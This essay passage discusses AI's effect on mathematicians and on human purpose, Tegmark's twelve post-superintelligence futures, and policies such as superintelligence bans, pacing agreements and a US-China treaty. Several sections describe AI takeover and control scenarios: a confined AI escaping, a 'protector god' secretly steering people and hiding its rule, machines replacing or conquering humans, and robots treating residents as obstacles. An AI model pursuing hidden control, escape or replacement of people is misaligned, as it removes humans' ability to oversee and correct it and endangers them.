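Mathematicians had much less time to adjust. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and by 10 October, when Leech and colleagues wrote about them, it had withdrawn three of the proofs. Proofs and Prompts collected mathematicians' reactions that week. Henry Wilton called open problems a resource that gives mathematicians structure and long-term goals. Williams was sad that solving problems no longer sets mathematicians apart. Roman Sauer argued that mathematicians would be left with a shrinking role if they retreated to whatever still seems distinctively human. He wanted a much broader idea of what a mathematician does.

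Some mathematicians have already stopped ending their papers with open conjectures so that bots cannot collect them, and others publish early for fear that AI will reach their results first, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done", and people on social media mocked the group for saying so.

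The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had little sympathy for that complaint. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he also gives a practical reason for keeping human understanding at the centre, since mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them. He concedes that this reason doesn't apply to anyone happy to leave the understanding to AI too.

Mathematicians were very upset, and they had more reason to be than chess players, who kept playing after Deep Blue. A chess tournament can ban computers, and every game starts afresh. But once a machine has proved a theorem, a mathematician can no longer be the first to know it. She can still look for her own proof without reading the machine's, but nobody is waiting for her answer. The problem is worse for students. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Children spend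 years learning chess, but they can expect to win games against each other long before they play well. These reactions came in the first few days, though, and mathematicians may feel differently after a few years.

### Whether games can fill a life

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules that forbid this because she wants the activity they make possible. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits imagined a utopia where machines supply everything people want, including knowledge, and argued that only games would be left. Someone who built a house there would be playing a game, because he could have had a house without building it.

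By this definition, mathematics could become a game if mathematicians agreed not to look up the answers. Hiding conjectures from bots is a crude version of this rule, but it fails as soon as one person breaks it. Suits's Grasshopper has a deeper worry, that people could not bear to think their lives were only games and would convince themselves that handmade houses were better or that scientists needed to solve old problems again.

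In *Automation and Utopia*, John Danaher (2019) argues that most jobs are bad for the people who do them, so losing jobs need not be a tragedy. He worries more that automation will cut the link between people's efforts and good outcomes, and leave people passive. People could try to stay useful by merging with machines, but Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, where people live largely for games and other projects with low stakes, which need not take place on a computer. Skill, effort and friendship are just as real in a game, although winning at chess is a smaller achievement than curing a disease.

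In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) distinguishes losing jobs from losing the point of all useful effort. In what he calls shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people can still usefully exercise to keep fit, grow vegetables to eat and bring up their children. In deep redundancy, a pill would keep them just as fit, the machine's vegetables would taste better, and a robot might even be a better parent. The usual advice to take up a useful hobby helps only with shallow redundancy. Deep redundancy would require technology far more advanced than machines that can do every job.

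Even then, Bostrom thinks people could enjoy themselves, have interesting experiences, do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as in games. They could also find purpose in their ties to other people. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a robot with a better voice couldn't take his place. Her preference is similar to that of the people who bought handmade gifts, except that nobody has to pay. These ties seem to be the most secure source of purpose, because they depend on people caring about each other rather than being better than machines at anything.

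### What a job provides besides money

The case against this comes mainly from studies of unemployment. In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory had closed and most families had lost their income from work. The villagers had plenty of time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many books from the local library as before, and the men walked slowly and often could not say how they had spent the day. Jahoda later argued that besides pay, a job gives people a structure for their time, regular contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and a reason to be active.

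Poverty, rather than the lack of work, may have caused much of the apathy in Marienthal. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley, Lane and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of work and income in an experiment with 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Some received a weekly payment, some received work for the same pay, and some received neither. Work improved people's well-being much more than money alone, and 66% of those given work were willing to continue for a while without pay. This is strong evidence that income is not enough, though people in a refugee camp have unusually few other things to do.

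Another result suggests that part of the harm is shame at not working when society expects it, and that this shame would disappear if nobody had a job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They had no job before or after, but as pensioners they were no longer expected to have one.

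Most of the other benefits of a job do not depend on anyone needing the work. A chess club can provide weekly company, and a rating provides status. Shared purpose is harder to provide, but the singers in a choir need one another even if nobody else needs the choir. A job mainly adds compulsion, because an employee has to turn up even when she doesn't feel like it. Without compulsion, people may not use what is available to them, as in Marienthal, where they stopped using the library even though it was open to everybody.

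In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark gives a list much like Jahoda's. His includes friends, respect, the pleasure of doing something well and a sense of being needed. He is optimistic because people can find all of these outside work, in families, sports, clubs, schools, religious groups and political movements. That is true today, but these groups do many things that need doing, such as looking after small children or feeding the poor. If machines did these things better, a volunteer could still feel needed by the other volunteers, but perhaps not by the people she had come to help.

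## Tegmark's twelve futures and the attempts to choose among them

Whether people can spend their lives on games, choirs and friends after an intelligence explosion depends on whether they survive and who is in charge. In chapter 5 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes twelve ways the next 10,000 years could go. He asks readers which they would want, without predicting any of them.

The table is based on the short descriptions in Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017). Some of the weak points in the last column are Tegmark's, and others follow from the descriptions.

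| Future | Group | Superintelligence? | Who is in charge | What people do | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Coexistence | Yes | Nobody; property rights keep the peace | Trade and mix with machines | Machines stop respecting people's property |
| Benevolent dictator | Coexistence | Yes | The AI, openly | Pick a way of life from those it offers | The AI turns out to want something else |
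| Protector god | Coexistence | Yes | The AI, in secret | Live much as they do now, but more happily | People find out |
| Enslaved god | Coexistence | Yes, in confinement | Whoever controls the AI | Live on what it produces | It escapes, or people fight over it |
| Zookeeper | Coexistence | Yes | The AI | Live in captivity and lament it | The AI loses interest in them |
| Conquerors | Replacement | Yes | The AI | Nothing; they are dead | A war between machines |
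| Descendants | Replacement | Yes | The AI | Live well and die out | People insist on having more children |
| Egalitarian utopia | Prevention | No | People, cyborgs and uploads | Create and explore on a guaranteed income | Somebody builds a superintelligence |
| Gatekeeper | Prevention | One, which blocks any other | People, except over AI research | Live with robots slightly less able than they are | A fault in the gatekeeper |
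| 1984 | Prevention | No | A human surveillance state | Live under constant watch | A revolt or a secret laboratory |
| Reversion | Prevention | No | People | Live without modern technology, like the Amish | One group keeps its technology and conquers the rest |
| Self-destruction | Prevention | No | Nobody | Nothing; they are dead | It is already the end |

Self-destruction counts as a way of preventing superintelligence only because nobody is left to build it. The consultancy Innovation Vista groups it with the other extinction scenarios, apparently following Tegmark's own sorting.

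People control a superintelligence in only one of these futures, the enslaved god. Tegmark believes that some AI researchers aim for it by default, and warns that the machine might break out. The benevolent dictator seems more likely to make people happy. It divides the Earth into sectors for pursuits such as knowledge, art, religion, games and parties, and bans harming others in all of them. In the knowledge sector, people can ask it to lead them close to a discovery and let them take the last step themselves. Mathematicians who wanted to keep doing mathematics as a game would need somebody to hide the answers from them, and this dictator could do that reliably.

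### Property rights among far richer machines

In the libertarian utopia, people share the planet with superintelligent machines, cyborgs (part human, part machine) and uploads (human minds copied into software). Some zones are for machines, some are mixed, and some are for people only.

Tegmark describes how machines might come to own things. If a self-driving car causes an accident, the law could hold the car itself liable and let it carry its own insurance. A car that can hold an insurance policy could also hold money, and machines that invest better than people could end up owning most of the economy. He points out that corporations, which aren't human either, already own most of it. Unlike a corporation, which belongs to its shareholders, the car would own itself.

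Robin Hanson has given perhaps the best reason why such machines might leave people's property alone. Machines would need property law to deal with one another, and robbing people would weaken that law. Similarly, young workers could easily overpower pensioners and seize their savings, but they don't, partly because the same law protects the workers' own savings.

This works only if the machines can't apply one set of laws to themselves and another to people. In 1832 Georgia gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery, despite US treaties that recognised the Cherokees' right to it, and the settlers continued to respect one another's titles.

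The incentive to take people's property could also grow. In Tegmark's terms, the arrangement lasts only if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by changing their behaviour alone. Suppose people's land is worth 10 to the machines, but they would lose 50 through fighting and lost trust if they seized it, so they leave it alone. If the machines' economy grows a hundredfold, the land may be worth 1,000 to them. They may also lose more from lost trust, since they have more trade at stake, but people's own ability to punish them does not grow.

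Even perfectly secure property rights protect only people who own property. Suppose machines bid up the price of a house plot from $200,000 to $20 million in a town that taxes land at 1% a year. The owner would then owe $200,000 a year in tax. She could sell and be rich, as long as there was somewhere left to buy. A tenant on the same street would have to leave. Zones reserved for people would help both of them, but they work by forbidding machines to buy land there, so people in this libertarian utopia would be safest in the places that depart most from its principles.

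### Whether a merged person keeps up or disappears

People could try to keep up by merging with the machines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2017 that this was probably the best outcome available.

Suppose a cyborg's machine half thinks a thousand times as fast as her brain. If she has to approve every decision, the pair works at her brain's pace and falls behind machines that act without human approval. If the machine half decides by itself, the pair keeps up with those machines, but she herself probably doesn't. Human-machine chess teams had the same problem once human advice no longer improved the programs' play.

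She could instead replace her brain bit by bit with something faster. If each step preserved her memories and character, she would have some reason to call the result herself. But a mind that keeps up with a superintelligence has to think very differently from any human mind, so the better she keeps up, the weaker that reason becomes.

Uploading may also come too late to help. Tegmark reports that most AI researchers and neuroscientists guess that engineers will find a quicker way to superintelligence than copying a brain. If so, machines would already be far ahead of people when the first uploads arrived. He suspects that these machines would find an uploaded person about as interesting as people would find a simulated mouse, so they might rarely run one even though they could.

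Copying also makes it unclear who benefits. If the scan leaves the original person alive, two people remember the same childhood, and the original is no better off. The upload may not be well off either. Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that, because uploads are cheap to copy, competition between them would push their wages down to roughly the cost of running them.

### Whether hidden control is still freedom

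In Tegmark's "protector god" scenario, an AI knows almost everything and can do almost anything, but it intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control. For example, a pilot about to misread an instrument might happen to look again. Many people doubt that the AI exists.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined someone who secretly watches a man make a decision, ready to interfere if the man is about to make a choice the watcher doesn't want. The man makes the desired choice unaided, so the watcher does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that the man is responsible for his choice even though he could not have chosen otherwise. By that standard, people under a protector god that rarely intervenes still make most of their own choices.

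The political philosopher Philip Pettit would disagree. He argues that a slave whose kindly master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. Pettit's account seems the better one here, since the danger of unchecked power is that it may be used badly. People who don't know they have a ruler can't remove it after a terrible mistake, as voters can remove a government. The Omegas in Tegmark's story also benefited from people not knowing about them.

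People could agree to it in advance by voting to build the machine and then forget about it, somewhat as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast. But Ulysses bound only himself, and only for an afternoon, whereas the vote would also bind the voters' grandchildren, who had not agreed to it.

To stay hidden, the machine would also have to let some people die. It could stop a tumour before anybody noticed it, but it could not make a large one vanish in front of a doctor. It would decide how many people died so that the rest could go on feeling in control.

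### Whether approving of the heirs makes replacement acceptable

In the descendants scenario, machines replace people gently. A worldwide one-child policy shrinks the population, some people bring up robot children, and everyone lives so well that they consider themselves the most fortunate generation. If every couple had exactly one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, so eight billion people would fall to one after 33 generations, or about a thousand years.

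Tegmark compares these people to parents proud of a child who is smarter than they are and will achieve what they only dreamed of. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because the machines kill nobody and everybody alive today will die and leave the world to someone else anyway. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who imagined rising water covering human abilities, called future robots our "mind children" in 1988.

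But proud parents are usually free to have a second child. Even if two-thirds of people approved of the policy, the other third still couldn't have the families they wanted. The approval would also be suspect, because AI systems can already out-persuade champion debaters, and machines that ran the world would presumably have much influence over its schools and news. Consent would mean much more if people gave it beforehand, while they could still refuse.

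People might also approve of their machine heirs because they wrongly believe the machines have feelings, and once humans were gone, nobody would be left to regret the mistake. Tegmark thinks a universe full of machines that feel nothing would be "a huge and meaningless waste of space", however impressive their buildings. Talking to the heirs would not settle whether they feel anything, because a machine trained on human writing can talk about its feelings whether or not it has any.

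A graceful exit also requires the machines to wait a thousand years. In the interview that InternetUA reported in October 2026, Tegmark imagined robots that want to cover California with data centres. When residents try to stop them from demolishing houses, the robots see the residents as an obstacle and justify what follows as self-defence. These robots want the land sooner than a one-child policy would free it.

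### The readers' favourite

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) charts the first 14,866 people's answers to an online questionnaire that accompanied the book. The questions included whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, and which of the twelve futures they preferred. According to a study guide to the book, the favourite was egalitarian utopia. In this future there is no private property, everybody receives a basic income, and nobody has much incentive to build a superintelligence.

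The respondents chose to take part, and people who read a book about AI, or visit the website of an institute that worries about it, are not typical. A random sample of the same size would have had a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but that figure doesn't account for self-selection. With twelve options, a future could come first with only 9% of the votes. Anyone who wanted a friendly superintelligence had to choose between the libertarian utopia, the benevolent dictator and the protector god, which may have split their support.

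Egalitarian utopia, the favourite, is unstable because somebody may build a superintelligence anyway, out of curiosity or for power. People who choose it could therefore end up with one of the other futures.

### Whether anybody is in a position to choose

Tegmark told Democracy Now! in July 2026 that asking what will happen makes people sound like bystanders "eating popcorn". He wants them to ask what they want to happen instead. New Yorkers, he argues, don't wonder whether restaurants will give them salmonella, because the city has food inspectors. He says AI is the only American industry less regulated than sandwiches.

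However, New York has a single city government, while no government can regulate AI for the whole world. Suppose two companies both prefer a slow race to a fast one, but each would rather go fast than be the only one to slow down. Both then go fast and get the outcome they like less. Tegmark's book describes today's competing countries and corporations as stuck in roughly this kind of equilibrium. Wanting a different future isn't enough to get out of it, so somebody has to change what each company or country gains by racing.

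### Prohibition

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only when scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill.

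The bill's wording may matter as much as its penalties. According to the official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This threshold is much lower than the usual one for superintelligence, and a court might well find that current frontier models already meet it.

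The bill is unlikely to pass soon. According to Common Dreams, Sanders urged what he called the new Democratic majority to ban superintelligence after the November elections. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

The most serious objection to a ban comes from Tegmark's own 2017 book, where he wrote that only a global totalitarian state could enforce a broad renunciation of technology, because any group that refused would grow rich and powerful enough to take over. The ban he now supports is much narrower. Training a frontier model requires large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors can find without spying on everyone.

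But the inspectors' task would get harder. If the number of chips needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. The inspectors would then have to search far more buildings, or governments would have to restrict research that makes AI more efficient. Either measure would bring the ban closer to the surveillance state in Tegmark's table of futures.

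*Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that the companies rely on an old story about machines improving themselves. If Newport is right, a ban on superintelligence alone would sacrifice very little, although a pause on all advanced AI would still sacrifice a lot. His view was easier to defend in September than ten weeks later, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though proving a theorem is not the same as designing a better machine.

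### Useful tools without general autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI is most dangerous when it combines intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting the shapes of proteins but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. Aguirre would allow systems like these and prohibit machines that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. People could still have AI that designs drugs or helps with homework.

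Unfortunately, a tool can easily be turned into an agent. Even if a model only answers questions, somebody can write a short program that carries out each answer and prompts the model for the next step. A law would have to cover such programs too, and anyone with access to the model could write one.

Customers also want autonomous systems. An agent that finishes a job saves an employer more than a tool that an employee has to operate, so a company that sold only tools would lose business to one that sold agents. Aguirre's proposal would therefore have to be enforced almost as widely as a ban, but it would give up fewer of the benefits.

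### A slower pace

In July 2026, more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. Their reason, quoted by Democracy Now!, was that society may need "the option to buy time". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went a little further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside each company, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* reports that Anthropic committed to the first of these alone and that Altman promised to match it.

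Nobody has said when to slow down or by how much. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that by mid-November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all recently released new models, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public. Its new shareholders may lose money if it delays. An agreement between companies to slow down could also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less. The companies would therefore probably need the government's permission, which Trump has shown no wish to give.

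### A deal between the United States and China

In Plan A, the preferred path in the scenario *AI 2040*, a sequel to *AI 2027*, the United States and China agree by treaty to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI still transforms the economy before then. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* reports that output grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. If output doubled in each of the five years after 2032, the economy would be 48 times as large in 2037 as in 2031.

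The newsletter calls this absurd because the public would never put up with such disruption, and it questions whether the rest of the scenario is worth taking seriously. It mentions that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs. Public resistance is a good reason to doubt the growth figures, but a treaty could work just as well with slower growth and would probably be easier to defend to voters.

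Cheating is a more serious problem for the treaty. Arms-control treaties worked partly because countries could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and because a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war. A single hidden training run might be decisive if it produced a superintelligence, so each side would have a reason to cheat as soon as it suspected the other, even if neither had wanted to. Inspecting data centres would help, but inspectors would also have to watch for software that needed fewer chips.

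A treaty may still be possible. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and wants a temporary global pause, told Common Dreams that China is also worried about the risk and that giving up on an international policy too early is a "loser attitude". A government that fears losing control of its own machines has a reason to stop even if it doubts its rival's promises.

### No brakes

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He uses the term for AI in general, so he may have meant only that he would encourage the industry. His main argument is about China. In July he said America was well ahead and that he didn't want restrictions to leave it in second place.

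Jensen Huang, a founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued that gloomy predictions scare off investment that would make AI safer as well as more useful. His company sells most of the chips that frontier models run on, so it would lose a great deal from a slowdown. But his argument has some merit, because engineers often make a technology safer by using it and fixing what goes wrong.

Besides competition with China and profits, another argument for speed is that superintelligence could save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a five-year delay would mean 150 million more deaths. A disaster that killed everyone would kill about eight billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that disaster by about two percentage points or more. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI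 wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, and at that level a two-point reduction is a modest goal for five years of safety work. If the chance is only 1%, even eliminating it would not justify the delay.

The argument about China holds only if the winner can control what it has built. A country that finished first but lost control of the machine would have won nothing, and hurrying leaves less time to learn how to control it. Trump's position makes most sense for AI that remains a tool, which is also the kind Aguirre would allow.

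### Wang's rejection of a handover

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he also criticised the "lazy" idea that superintelligence is inevitable and only needs to be made safe. He believes AI could instead give everyone more control over their lives, but probably only if the whole industry leaves its "default path".

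Wang thinks machines already have enough intelligence to surpass people in every field, and lack only know-how, practical connections and experiments. He expects models to automate AI research because he considers it much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. But he gives rather little attention to the research tasks that agents still fail, where judgement seems to be a large part of the problem.

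He also finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. If they can't control it and shouldn't hand control to it, the obvious conclusion is that nobody should build it, but Wang did not draw that conclusion. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained to his followers that Wang never suggested Meta would slow down or the government should make it. Fithian would immediately stop the training of new frontier models and negotiate with China.

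Wang replied to his critics the next day, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reprints. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and had signed the industry's voluntary safety accord. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on every AI company to devote the vast majority of its compute to serving customers rather than to recursive self-improvement.

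An inspector could at least measure compliance with Zuckerberg's proposal, but a limit on research's share of compute would not stop research compute from growing. If a company kept only a fifth of its compute for research and tripled its total every year, its research compute would match its original total after about a year and a half. Meta also wants to serve customers anyway.

### What Americans want

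The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October that 64% of Americans in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that people wanted to slow development but not stop it. They could still support a ban on superintelligence, which would not affect most other AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults and found that about three-quarters wanted strong regulation. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, so the AP-NORC poll is better evidence, but the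 two broadly agree.

It is harder to tell what people would give up, because AP-NORC's poll didn't make them choose between aims, as a government might have to. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many wanted it to protect workers, and most wanted it to help the economy grow. The answers about competing with China are more revealing, because slightly fewer than half thought it was highly important, although it is Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down.
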